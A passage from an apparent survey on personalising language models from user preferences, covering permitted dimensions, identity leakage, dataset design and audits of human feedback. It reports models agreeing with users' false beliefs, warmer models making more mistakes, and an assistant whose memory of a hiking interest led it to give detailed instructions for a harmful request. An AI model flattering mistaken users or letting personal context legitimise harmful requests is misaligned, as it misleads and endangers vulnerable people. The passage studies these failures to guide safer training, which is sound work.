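The common precaution would delete the rows for religion and political slant. There is a good case for deleting political slant, because once training has magnified a slight lean, a safeguard that shows the user other views has to work against the reward. The case is weaker for religion, because many religious preferences are practical ones about what to cook or wear. Ignoring them does some harm, and learning them carries little risk as long as the user has stated them openly.

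A taste for certain foods can suggest a religion, even though most lists of identity-related dimensions don't include diet. Gârbacea notes that seemingly innocuous preferences can also reveal political views, health conditions and sexual orientation, so deleting an identity-related dimension doesn't remove every trace of it from the remaining ones.

Warmth is hard to classify because whether it is safe to personalise can change during a conversation. Gârbacea lists tone as free to personalise, but emotionally charged situations as needing safeguards. A system that stores one warmth setting per user would use the same setting for small talk and for a conversation about fasting.

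### A model trained without identity

*Whose Boat Does it Float?*, by Nishant Balepur and colleagues, shows such a restriction in practice. In ordinary preference data, the less popular response counts as worse, but Balepur and colleagues suspected that some people would have good reasons to prefer it. When someone asked about taking brownies to a cake sale, most people chose the direct answer. A practical person might have wanted the rejected one, which also explained how to package the brownies.

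They had a language model read each pair of responses and write a one-sentence description of a user who would prefer a given response. The descriptions left out protected attributes such as race to limit stereotyping. Where a dataset contained deliberately harmful responses, they used only the part labelled safe, because only users who, for example, like misleading people would prefer a harmful response. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO to fit its answers to these descriptions.

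The resulting model was better at personalising, but it treated every description as harmless. Balepur and colleagues found that a hostile or irrelevant description could make it produce inaccurate, biased or irrelevant text. The training data probably explains both this and the model's tendency to confirm a user's existing view. Every example rewarded the model for following the description, and none showed a description it should ignore. Keeping race and gender out of the data changed which descriptions the model trained on, but it still learned to follow descriptions in general, including any that a user writes later.

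A developer who relies on a permitted list therefore has to apply it to both the model's input and its training data. Balepur and colleagues suggest screening descriptions before the model uses them, telling the model in its standing instructions to ignore harmful requests, and adding undesirable descriptions to the training data so it learns when to decline. They leave all three to future work.

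Their experiment doesn't measure how much harm the restriction prevented, because the comparison model learned from the same kind of choices without any descriptions, rather than from descriptions that included identity. A direct test would train two models on the same users' data, one with the identity-related preferences and one without, and test both for harm in the same way. None of the other personalisation studies described above made this comparison. Without it, the case for leaving identity out rests on what we know about how training works, and we can't say how large the benefit is.

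### When a permitted dimension does harm

The argument for a short list holds only if the dimensions on it are safe to amplify, and warmth is a counterexample. Warmth could make the list because it is unrelated to identity, users may well divide evenly over it, and it belongs to tone, which Gârbacea would let a model learn freely. Yet among the rubrics that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, the one for supportiveness had the largest effect on inappropriate agreement.

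In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained several language models to answer more warmly and compared them with the originals on questions where mistakes matter, such as medical ones. The warmer models made more mistakes. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Someone who is frightened of gaining weight and asks whether 400 calories a day is enough is in a similar position, because they are distressed and may believe something false.

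Confidence is another such dimension. Gârbacea describes one user who likes responses that acknowledge uncertainty and another who likes confident assertions, and calls both preferences legitimate. Both may be legitimate at the strength found in the data, but an assistant that sounds confident in 98% of its answers must sometimes present a guess as a fact, and she lists factual accuracy among the things that must never vary between users.

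A model trained on warm examples may also learn to agree more, because people who write warmly tend to do both. The developer could separate the two habits by collecting pairs of responses that make the same correction, one kindly and one coolly. A preference for the kind response would teach the model only about wording. Such pairs cost more to produce than ordinary ones, and someone would have to check that both corrections are equally clear, because writers often soften a criticism until readers barely notice it.

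Another reply is to keep the list but test each dimension before adding it. The developer trains or instructs a model to behave at each extreme of the dimension and runs the safety tests on both versions. The tests for length would include questions about drug doses, and those for warmth would include users who are both upset and mistaken. Testing the extremes is necessary because training may push the model beyond the strength of preference found in the data.

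The method is still defensible given these replies, but the original argument for it is weaker. The developer can't tell from a dimension's name whether it is safe, so listing "tone" as allowed isn't enough. Training on individual users' style can also weaken a model's safety in general.

### Users whom the average already ignores

For any preference not on the list, the model does what pooled training taught it to do, and pooled training favours the majority. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications. By the formula for trained models, if the model gave both kinds of answer equally often before training and beta is 0.1, the 40% would get the answers they want about 2% of the time. She adds that someone can be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once, and is then badly served on all three. If the three preferences were unrelated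 and 40% of people were in the minority on each, about 6% would be in the minority on all three.

If the list of permitted preferences excludes identity, the model can never adapt to preferences tied to religion or ethnicity. Gârbacea notes that most annotators are English-speaking, Western and educated, so the people affected are often those whose preferences were already scarce in the data.

In *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of what a model assumes about people it knows nothing about. They wrote or collected 1,936 questions whose best answer depends on something about the user, such as age, country, religion or a health condition. They tested four commercial and open models, one of which, Qwen-3.5-27B, also judged whether each answer suited the user, including its own answers. When the models saw only the question, about 10% of their answers suited the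 user's country and 25% suited the user's religion. Low scores were unavoidable because the models had no information about the user. It is more telling that most answers to location questions assumed the user was in the United States or another Western country, and that the models seldom asked for the missing information or said they didn't have it. Leaving identity out therefore doesn't make a model neutral, because the model then treats everyone as a member of the group it has seen most often.

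When Okite and colleagues told the models the relevant fact outright, over 99% of the answers suited the user's religion. Only 55% did when the models were instead given a past conversation that revealed the religion indirectly. In one example, a user had mentioned a neighbourhood masjid, or mosque, while talking about something else. When the user asked for taco ideas, the model had that conversation in its context but still suggested a taco fried in beer batter as one of the options.

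These results suggest a way to meet the objection without learning anyone's identity. The user can state a need, such as food without pork or alcohol, and the system can store only that. A stated need is more reliable than a guess from old conversations. It is also more accurate than a group label, since not every Muslim wants the same recipes and some people who aren't Muslim also want food without pork or alcohol.

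Balepur and colleagues' training results offer some support for this. They compared their model with one trained by ordinary DPO that received the same descriptions only when answering. Their model won about 57% of comparisons when the description fitted the popular response and about 62% when it fitted the unpopular one, averaged over personalisation and quality and excluding ties. So people with less common needs gained more, even though the training data did not describe anyone's race or gender.

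This evidence is weaker than it looks. A language model judged the comparisons, and it agreed with two of the paper's authors on personalisation only 62% of the time. Eight students who wrote their own descriptions also found the trained model more personalised, clearly on one dataset and slightly on the other. But the uncommon needs were mostly things like wanting a blunter answer or a more fanciful memory aid, and a method that serves those people well may still do little for a religious or ethnic minority.

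Asking people to state their needs can also burden some users more than others. Kirk and colleagues observe that minority communities may need the most adjustment from a system's defaults, and so end up doing the most work to get it. A company could reduce this burden by improving the defaults, for example by having the assistant ask which country the user is in before it recommends a bank. That would help whether or not the system learns anything about individuals.

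### When a safe answer depends on who is asking

Personal information can create risks, but a model sometimes needs it to avoid harm. *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, by Wu, Sun and colleagues, gives the example of a person who asks whether it is selfish to want everything to stop sometimes. Gentle agreement that everyone needs a pause would suit a 27-year-old who is joking about work stress, but it could be dangerous for a 19-year-old who is considering suicide.

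Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called PENGUIN to measure how facts about a user affect the safety of a model's answers. Its scenarios cover seven high-risk areas of life, and each combines a question with a set of facts about the person asking. Language models answered each question with and without the facts, and evaluators scored the answers for safety on a five-point scale. The average score rose from 2.79 without the facts to 4.00 with them. Wu and colleagues describe the improvement as "up to 43.2% on average", but this seems to be the typical gain rather than the largest, since the two averages differ by about 43%.

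The evaluators always saw the facts about the user, even when the model hadn't. The scores therefore measure how well an answer suited that particular person, and a model without those facts was bound to lose points. This is a reasonable way to define safety for an individual, but the low scores don't show that answers given without context were dangerous for people in general.

The most helpful facts were about the person's emotions, mental health and history of self-harm. A list that bars only facts about identity (religion, ethnicity, gender or political allegiance) would not block these, even though they are highly sensitive.

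Age is closer to identity. Okite and colleagues tested four models on 43 requests about alcohol or explicit material, all from users who were supposed to be teenagers. Given only the question, the models gave an answer suitable for a teenager 2% to 16% of the time, though many of the other answers would have been acceptable for an adult. The rate was 91% to 100% when the age was stated, and 26% to 51% when a past conversation only implied it.

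Stating the user's age didn't always work. When the same teenagers asked for something to watch, only 23% to 55% of the answers were suitable. The judge used a strict standard, counting an answer as unsuitable if it included even one R-rated film without a good explanation. Still, the models had evidently learned to be careful about alcohol and pornography with young people, and hadn't applied the same care to films.

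Keeping more data doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Systems with a memory usually look for past conversations on a similar topic, but a person's age may come up in a conversation about something else. On the hardest 895 questions in LUCid, a standard search put a relevant conversation among its top five results less than 1% of the time. Okite and colleagues chose conversations unlike the question, so this is close to a worst case, but it shows that a system can store a safety-relevant fact and still answer as if it didn't have it.

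A developer can accept all this and still keep identity off the list, because the list governs preferences, and details such as age are facts. An assistant can use the fact that a user is 15 to refuse to help them buy vodka without being trained to please 15-year-olds. It doesn't have to store such facts permanently either. Wu and colleagues built a system that asks the user for the most useful facts before it answers. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%.

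*PSG-Agent* (2025) keeps the two uses of personal information apart. One component builds a profile from the current request and the chat history. Another uses the profile to estimate several kinds of harm and combines them into a risk score from 0 to 100. Depending on the score, the system allows the request, allows it with safeguards, refuses but offers an alternative, or refuses outright. It then enforces the resulting criteria at several checkpoints while the assistant works. The language model needs no retraining, so nothing in the profile affects what the model is rewarded for. The weak point is the first component, which has to infer facts from past conversations, and the models in LUCid were bad at that.

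Personal facts can also make a model less careful. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes an assistant that remembered its user's interest in hiking. When the user made a harmful request, the assistant interpreted it as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions. The paper calls this intent legitimation. Its benchmark compares assistants with and without such memories on the same harmful requests, using five memory systems and five language models. Any test that screens out identity-related preferences, and most that screen out harmful ones, would still let the model adapt to an interest in hiking.

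A restriction on identity would therefore not have prevented the mistake, but a rule that profile facts can only make the system more cautious could have. The system first decides, without looking at the profile, whether to answer the request. If it refuses, the refusal stands, and if it agrees, the profile can still make the answer more cautious. A teenager would get more protection, but a hiker's profile would not make the system more permissive. The drawback is that the rule also applies to people with good reasons to ask, so a nurse whose profile mentions the job would get no franker answer about overdoses than anyone else.

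## Building balanced data and testing it for traces of identity

Ordinary preference pairs rarely differ only on permitted dimensions, so researchers often write the responses themselves. *Personalized Soups* (2023), a paper on serving conflicting preferences, is an early example. Its dataset, P-SOUPS, covers expertise, informativeness and style.

### Writing the responses and choosing the users

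Each dimension needs two poles that a reasonable person might want. In P-SOUPS, expertise runs from answers a primary-school child could follow to answers for a doctoral student in the field, and informativeness runs from brief answers to ones that include all the background. Style runs from friendly to unfriendly, and it is doubtful whether the unfriendly pole should be offered. If training exaggerates it, the result may come close to the contempt that the hostile user wants. A developer could offer "warm" and "matter-of-fact" instead, but would still have to test whether the warm pole makes the model agree with false claims.

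For every prompt, the developer then needs one response for each combination of poles, so three dimensions require eight responses. All the combinations are necessary because traits tend to occur together. For example, a language model told to write for experts will probably also write longer answers. Unless the data include short expert answers and long simple ones, a reward model can't learn to tell expertise from length.

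The eight responses should contain the same facts and warnings. Developers can check this by showing pairs to people who know nothing about the intended users and asking which response is better. If 70% choose the expert version, it may be more accurate as well as more technical, and someone should compare the two before the pair goes into the dataset.

Eight responses make 28 pairs, of which twelve differ on one dimension, twelve on two and four on all three. The pairs that differ on one dimension are the most useful, since a choice between them can only be about that dimension. When a pair differs on two, some users have no clear choice. For example, someone who wants short, friendly answers might pick either a short unfriendly one or a long friendly one. Any rule for choosing between them would add a preference that nobody stated, so it is safer to leave such pairs out.

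The developer assigns an equal number of users to each of the eight combinations, so when two responses differ on only one dimension, half the users choose each. This is easy with simulated users, but with real people some combinations will be rare. If 5% of volunteers want long, simple, matter-of-fact answers, finding 50 of them takes about 1,000 volunteers. The number of combinations also doubles with every new dimension, reaching 1,024 for ten. *Personalized Soups* avoids this problem by training a separate model for each pole of each dimension and merging the relevant ones when a user asks a question, so ten dimensions need 20 models.

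Next, the developer screens the responses as well as the prompts for harmful content, because a harmless question can have a harmful answer at one pole, such as a brief reply about a medicine that omits the maximum dose. When one of the eight responses fails, the developer should either repair it or discard the whole set. Deleting only the short replies that fail would leave the medical questions with more long answers than short ones.

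Finally, the developer must keep some users out of training to test the model on new people. Splitting the data by choices isn't enough, because training on some of a person's choices already teaches the model about that person. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for inferring stable traits from preferences, used different people and conversations for training and testing. A stricter test also withholds one whole combination of preferences, to check whether the model can serve users whose combination wasn't in the training data.

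### Balanced as a whole, one-sided for each user

Each simulated user in the P-SOUPS dataset is perfectly consistent, yet as a group they divide almost evenly. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports some disagreement between users on virtually every pair, and on 98% of pairs at least 30% of users went against the majority. Individual users matched the majority only 51% to 59% of the time. The average across users could hardly be lower, because the majority on any pair includes at least half of them.

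The table shows the same thing for four invented users who each compared ten pairs of short and long responses. The last column applies the earlier formula for a trained model, with an even start and a beta of 0.5.

| User | Short response chosen | Reward gap in favour of short | Short answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 99% |
| B | 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 69% |
| C | 4 of 10 | −0.41 | 31% |
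| D | 1 of 10 | −2.20 | 1% |
| All four, pooled | 20 of 40 | 0 | 50% |

The pooled model doesn't drift, but all four personal models exaggerate the preferences in their users' choices. The four personal models also average 50% short answers, so a developer who monitors only the overall share won't see the problem. To detect it, the developer has to compare the answers each user receives with that user's own choices.

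Data that is balanced overall can also be unbalanced on a particular topic. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 comparisons between an encouraging and a critical tone, with 500 wins for each. Fifty of them are about dieting, and encouragement won 40 of those. Because a reward model's score depends on the prompt, it can learn an 80% preference for encouragement on diets and almost no preference elsewhere. Even a pooled model would then drift towards encouraging dieters. Counting the choices separately for each sensitive topic would reveal the imbalance before training.

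### What other datasets let in

The preferences in P-SOUPS are easy to put into words. Zollo and colleagues wanted more complicated ones for PersonalLLM and avoided personas based on race or gender, which they considered reductive. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with eight responses from leading models of the time, and scored every response with ten public reward models. Each simulated user is a set of ten weights, and the user's score for a response is the weighted average of the ten reward model scores.

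This produced more varied tastes than the usual alternative. Among 1,000 such users, one response won a majority of votes on only about half the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues instead had a single reward model judge on behalf of 500 written personas, one response won a majority on nearly 90% of prompts.

But nothing in this design balances the preferences or keeps identity out. Dong and colleagues used a version with eight reward models as the users and found that the majority's choice matched one user's 93% of the time and another's only 33%. Zollo and colleagues also wanted the responses to differ in political viewpoint and culture. A model trained on the data could therefore learn identity-related preferences, and the developer would have trouble spotting those preferences because the weights don't describe anyone's tastes in words.

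Mixing reward models has another drawback. If all ten score agreement with a mistaken user above a correction, every weighted average does too, and no simulated user will prefer the correction. This could well happen, because the public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested often favoured agreement.

*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers a far wider range of preferences. Its dataset, AlignX, has over 1.3 million examples, about 93% of them from Reddit, and 90 dimensions taken from psychological theories, alignment research and the interest tags on content platforms. AlignX wouldn't meet the common precaution, because its dimensions include age group and gender, as well as a "need for aggression", defined as controlling, punishing or harming others by force. Other dimensions range from caring about truthfulness or harmlessness to being indifferent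 to it.

A program, rather than Reddit users, chose the preferred responses in these examples. A language model first graded each comment under a post on every dimension, and the program sorted the comments into three clusters by their grades. It picked two comments at random from different clusters and labelled one as preferred. It then assembled a matching "user" from a written description and up to 16 comments and 16 preference pairs with similar grades, taken from other discussions. This material may all come from different people.

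Because the program picks the preferred comment at random, it should pick an aggressive comment over a milder one about half the time. Balance makes the data worse here because it gives the preference for aggressive replies as much weight as its opposite, when perhaps one person in fifty wants such replies.

Li and colleagues used a Reddit collection that had already been filtered to remove adult content, and they removed usernames and contact details. Four people rated 500 of the written descriptions on criteria including accuracy, bias and safety, giving an average score of 8.82 out of 10. Li and colleagues also checked whether gender was associated with a need to be cared for and comforted, and found that the need was strong in 49.9% of examples for one gender and 48.2% for the other. This is reassuring about that pair, but gender could still be related to any of the other 88 dimensions,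 and they call for broader audits.

The labels may also not always measure the needs they name. The need for aggression correlates at 0.86 with the need for abasement, a wish to submit and accept blame. Li and colleagues suggest that these are two expressions of one trait, but it is equally possible that the grading model scored hostile comments high on both.

In *FSPO*, a method for learning a user's preferences from a few choices, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) left out preferences about values and concentrated on matters such as travel, where they expected any amplification of bias to be benign. But they still built identity into the data. They generated their 1,500 simulated users from combinations of age, gender and location, and wrote some questions for particular groups, such as those about retirement for older people and breast cancer screening for women.

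Singh and colleagues had a language model choose between pairs of responses on each user's behalf. They showed it every pair in both orders and discarded choices that changed with the order, an easy check worth copying. When a user's description didn't settle a choice, the model picked a response at random and added a line to the description so that later choices would be consistent. This reduced the average uncertainty about a choice from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly equivalent to going from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split. The resulting data are easier to learn from, but the process also gives users strong preferences that nothing in their original descriptions supported, and these preferences produce the largest reward gaps in personalised training.

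PRISM and Community Alignment record choices by real people. According to Zhang and colleagues, PRISM links the preferences of 1,500 participants from 75 countries to their demographic details. Participants were asked to have some conversations about values and controversial subjects and others on any topic. Community Alignment contains choices between responses written to reflect different values. A developer following the precaution would have to discard much of both datasets, since they were designed to capture disagreement about values. They are still useful for testing because, unlike the simulated datasets, they show what people in different groups actually prefer.

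### What simulated users can't show

Singh and colleagues also tried their model on 50 real people, who answered eleven questions each. They preferred its personalised answers to the original model's 68% of the time, compared with 83% for simulated users, so only part of the benefit carried over. The reported significance test treats each person's eleven responses as independent, so it overstates the certainty. The study also used harmless questions and did not follow anyone over time, so it can't show whether the answers strengthened anyone's preferences.

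Simulated users can match public opinion without resembling real individuals. Zollo and colleagues asked their simulated users questions from American opinion surveys and compared the answers with the public's. The simulated population scored 0.839, where 1 is a perfect match, and came closer to the public than any language model in the original survey study. But this score treats each question separately. If half the public wants higher spending and half wants higher taxes, they may be mostly the same people. A simulated population in which half want only higher spending and the other half want only higher taxes would score as well as one that reproduced this overlap.

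The simulated users in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM are also too consistent. They always agree with their own earlier choices, while Dong and colleagues think that real people probably do so at most about 90% of the time. If a simulated user shows the same preference in ten choices, that reliably predicts the eleventh. A training method that looks safe on these data may therefore overreact to a real person who chose on a whim.

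The most serious gap concerns identity. P-SOUPS users have no age or religion, so nobody can use them to test whether older people prefer longer answers. FSPO's users have an age, but a language model generated their preferences. Singh and colleagues, for example, expect a cooking video to suit younger learners and a recipe book to suit older ones. If a developer found that age predicted preferences in such data, the result would reflect the language model's associations with each age group and might have no bearing on actual people.

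### How identity returns through neutral preferences

Permitted preferences can carry traces of identity, as Gârbacea noted, and several weak traces together can identify a person's group more reliably than one. For example, two groups of equal size might differ on every permitted dimension, with 60% of the first group and 40% of the second preferring the same pole. Each dimension would be balanced overall, and the best guess of a person's group from one dimension would be right only 60% of the time. But if the dimensions were unrelated within each group, the best guess from nine of them would be right 73% of the time, and from 25, the length of Kim and colleagues' list, 85% of the time.

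Balanced dimensions are especially good at telling people apart, because a two-way question reveals the most about who is answering when it splits people evenly, and nothing when everyone answers the same way. As Singh and colleagues point out, a few choices between two responses can distinguish many user types. Eight choices can distinguish up to 256 types, and twenty can distinguish over a million.

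One version of FSPO writes a description of the user based on their choices, then uses it to answer. It won 90.3% of comparisons with the original model, against 82.6% for the version without this step. The original model won 90.9% when Singh and colleagues gave it the true description, so everyday choices had revealed nearly everything in the description that was useful for answering. The true descriptions started from age, gender and location, so the model may have recovered these too, but the win rates don't show whether it did.

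Zhang and colleagues warn that their own method may pick up sensitive attributes in this way, but their paper doesn't test for it.

Information about a group does harm only if the model acts on it. A pretrained model's training data contains a lot about which groups like what, so a cue may be enough. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked four widely used models for recommendations, using prompts that revealed the user's race. The recommendations varied with the user's race, and when asked about this, the models' answers tended to obscure it. This is good evidence that models use identity cues in the prompt, but it doesn't establish that a model would infer race from a preference for short answers. The models in LUCid often failed to use even a fairly plain hint about religion, so the effect probably depends on how strong the cue is and what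 the user asks for.

In subliminal preference transfer, a model trained on one group's choices in neutral conversations would also adopt that group's opinions on unrelated matters. An informal experiment described in a forum post tested for this using PRISM. It took about 600 preference pairs per country from raters in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, using only conversations without a set topic. It then used DPO to train a separate copy of a small, half-billion-parameter model on each country's pairs, and compared the four models' answers to international survey questions with public opinion in each country.

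None of the models was reliably closer to its own country's opinions. All four were closest to American and British opinion, wherever their training data came from. The American and British models differed slightly in style. Three of 22 features, including the number of colons, differed reliably, though with 22 comparisons about one would do so by chance. A classifier given all 22 features identified the right model 53% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing.

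This result deserves little weight. The post was not peer reviewed, and the forum automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with heavy help from language models. The model and the training sets were also very small. A larger model trained on far more data about each person might behave differently, so a developer can't treat the null result as evidence that neutral data are safe.

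### Testing for traces of identity

A developer can check a dataset and model in two stages, first measuring whether the permitted preferences reveal a withheld attribute, and then whether the trained model's answers vary with that attribute. The figures in the following example are invented.

A company allows personalisation on twelve dimensions, including length, formality and humour, and wants to know whether they reveal a user's political allegiance. It recruits 1,000 volunteers, half supporting one party and half another. The volunteers make the same kinds of choices as ordinary users and state their party separately. A different team stores the party data, which the team that trains the model never sees.

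The testers train a classifier on 500 of the volunteers to predict party from the twelve preferences, then test it on the other 500. Each half contains equal numbers from the two parties, so guessing would average 50% accuracy and, with 500 people, usually fall between 46% and 54%. The classifier gets 58%, so the preferences contain some information about party. The testers then leave out one preference at a time. Accuracy falls to 52% without formality, which suggests that much of that information came from formality.

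If the two groups differ in size, the testers should calculate accuracy separately for each group and average the two figures, which keeps the chance level at 50%. Otherwise, where 80% of people support one party, a classifier can be right 80% of the time by always naming that party.

In the second stage, the company uses only the permitted preferences to personalise the model for the 500 people whom the classifier hadn't seen. It asks each person's model the same 20 questions on contested topics, such as rent control. A grader who doesn't know which user or party each answer was written for decides which party's position it favours, if any. The answers favour the first party's position 40% of the time when written for that party's supporters and 31% of the time when written for the other party's supporters.

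To test whether luck could explain this nine-point gap, the testers shuffle the party labels among the 500 people and recalculate the gap, repeating this 1,000 times. They shuffle the labels by person rather than by answer because 20 answers written for one person are likely to resemble one another. Only three shuffles produce a gap of nine points or more in either direction, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The testers then retrain the model without formality, and the gap shrinks to two points, well within the range that shuffling produces.

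| Invented test result | All twelve dimensions | Without formality |
|---|---|---|
| Party predicted correctly (chance: 50%) | 58% | 52% |
| Gap between parties in the answers | 9 points | 2 points |

The company could now remove formality from its list. If many users value it, the company could instead have the model decide what to say without any user information, then adjust only the wording. It would have to repeat the second stage, because rewording can change how strongly an answer supports a position.

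The two stages may also give conflicting results. If the classifier succeeds but the answers don't differ, the preferences are a privacy risk, and the company should protect them as it would protect the attribute itself. If the answers differ but the classifier fails, something is probably wrong with the test. A model can't adapt its answers to a difference its input doesn't contain, so either the classifier missed a pattern or the grader reacted to style. For example, a grader might rate formal answers as more conservative even when they take the same position. Giving the grader a plain one-sentence summary of each answer would help to rule that out.

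The test works least well for small groups. If only 30 of the people tested belong to a religious minority, chance alone could put the classifier's accuracy for them anywhere from about 32% to 68%, and even a strong trace of identity might go unnoticed. Recruiting more of them helps, but requires asking them to disclose the attribute that the company promised not to use.

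## Auditing real user feedback for harmful preferences

A company that trains on its own users' ratings can't assign opposing preferences to two halves of its users, as the designer of a simulated dataset can. Training on the ratings reinforces whatever the users liked, including things nobody at the company has thought of. But the company can learn a good deal about those preferences before training by comparing the responses users chose with the ones they rejected and looking for recurring differences.

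### How to run an audit

The auditor starts with a list of features, such as agreeing with the user, refusing or sounding confident. For each pair of responses, a language model records which one shows the feature more, or that they don't differ. It may be easier to say which of two responses is friendlier than to score every response's friendliness consistently, as Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback Forensics*, which presents a toolkit for such measurements. People should label a few hundred of the same pairs to check the language model's labels.

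The auditor then counts how often the response with more of a given feature wins. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 pairs, the two responses differ in confidence in 400, and the more confident one wins 220 of these and loses 180. Its win rate is 55% in the pairs where confidence differs, and its margin over the whole dataset is 40 wins in 1,000 pairs, or 4 percentage points. The win rate matters more for training, because the reward model learns nothing about confidence from pairs in which the responses are equally confident. The margin also depends on how often the feature comes up, so a strong preference about something rare can look negligible.

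A simple count can mislead because features overlap. For example, longer responses tend to be better formatted and more confident. The auditor therefore also fits a regression that estimates the effect of each feature with the others held constant, then repeats the measurements within slices of the data, such as health questions or messages in which the user is wrong. With 40 features and 20 slices there are 800 results, and about 40 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so the auditor needs a stricter test. Finally, the auditor reads examples from every slice that looks suspicious.

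*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) derives its list of features from the data rather than fixing it in advance, so it can reveal preferences that nobody thought to list. The method turns each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active components, then finds 32 recurring kinds of difference, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a component is strong and describes what they have in common. Another model checks the description against 300 other pairs, and the method drops any description that doesn't fit.

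On average across seven datasets, these features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The rest came from something the features don't capture, which could include a harmful preference.

Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If both responses in every pair warn against a starvation diet, the data can't show whether a user on that diet would have chosen a response that praised it. An audit of those pairs would find no harmful preference even if the user had one.

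### When agreement wins

Sharma, Tong and colleagues carried out an early audit of this kind in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 label 23 features in each of 15,000 response pairs from the helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of the choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The effects were small, with no feature changing a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

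This finding supported the common explanation that models flatter people because people reward flattery. But the regression gives a single average effect for agreement, combining cases where the user was right with cases where the user was wrong. Although it controls for truthfulness, it can't show whether raters still favoured agreement when the user was mistaken.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these cases. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and graded the roughly 42,000 in which the user made some claim. The table adds margins for further subsets to those given earlier. Each margin is the percentage of pairs the more agreeable response won minus the percentage it lost.

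| Part of the data | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All graded pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Invalid claims from users open to correction | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |

Agreement with valid claims is harmless, so these results qualify the earlier finding without overturning it. The totals are also a poor guide to risk. HH-RLHF has the largest total, but Chatbot Arena's margin on invalid moral claims is about seven times that of HH-RLHF. If such claims made up 2% of the Arena pairs, they would add less than half a point to its total of 8.6, so a developer who looked only at the total would miss them.

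Ties hide risk in a similar way. In Chatbot Arena, the grader flagged only the winner for inappropriate agreement in 10.9% of pairs and only the loser in 8.8%. The difference is only about two percentage points, but when just one response was flagged, it won 55% of the time. By the formula for trained models, training on that preference with a beta of 0.1 would take a model from agreeing inappropriately half the time to doing so nearly 90% of the time, if nothing else affected the score.

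Other things also affect the score, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these labels to measure how much of the preference it would learn. Sharma and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. When they optimised responses against the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained partly on human choices, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest the reward model's other preferences may explain the mixed result.

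The slices also indicate which users are most at risk. In Chatbot Arena, the margin for agreement rose from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a mistake could do serious harm, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The dieter's questions belong in the high-stakes group, so Arena votes would be particularly bad training data for them.

Raters had good reason for some of their choices, because they disliked responses that challenged a user who was right. In Chatbot Arena, these responses lost in 6.3% of all pairs and won in 2.2%. Rewarding every correction would therefore teach the model to argue with users who are right. Any repair should apply only to corrections of false claims.

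A low total doesn't rule out a problem in one subset of the data either. Among American raters in Community Alignment, the margin on invalid factual claims was 10.1 points. That figure comes from 375 comparisons but only about 125 separate choices, because each choice among four responses produced three comparisons. The margin of error is roughly 7 points if the comparisons are treated as independent and 12 if each choice counts once. A developer should collect more data on this subset before drawing conclusions.

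The grading adds further uncertainty. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked three language models which response in a pair was more agreeable, any two models gave the same answer for only 54% to 61% of pairs, counting "neither" as an answer. The total margin was positive in every dataset under all three models' grades, so the direction of the totals seems reliable, but results for a subset of a few hundred pairs are much less so.

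### Votes against refusals

Real votes show harmful preferences besides the preference for agreement. Findeis and colleagues measured 40 traits in 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, collected in mid-2024. Their strength measure multiplies the agreement between votes and a trait beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the two responses differ on the trait. With chance set at 50%, as in their software, this equals wins minus losses divided by all pairs, so a strength of 0.11 is a margin of 11 percentage points.

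The votes most strongly rewarded structured formatting (0.17), length (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), examples (0.10) and confidence (0.10). Avoiding harm was not among the top five. Refusing to answer and admitting uncertainty or limitations each scored −0.05. A developer reading the list might well decide to ignore a five-point preference against refusals.

Movva and colleagues found that refusing had the largest effect of any feature in the Arena data. A response's predicted chance of winning was 31 points lower when only it refused than when only its rival did (about 35% versus 65%).

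The two results are compatible because the refusal feature occurs in 16% of the pairs, and 16% of 31 points is about 5 points. The match is partly luck because Movva and colleagues adjusted for length and removed questions with objectively correct answers.

A vote against a refusal isn't necessarily harmful, because models sometimes refuse reasonable requests. Movva and colleagues therefore read pairs in which the refusal feature was strong. In these pairs, one model had correctly refused a toxic request, and voters overwhelmingly chose the other model's response, which was often unsafe. HH-RLHF's raters, by contrast, were 14 percentage points less likely to choose a response if it went along with a violent or illegal request.

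Training on these votes can harm a model. Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the Arena data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The model answered 8.9% of the safety questions correctly, whereas guessing would have scored 25%. It had evidently learned to prefer unsafe responses, which is stronger evidence of harm than a count of votes.

### Local popularity and passing moods

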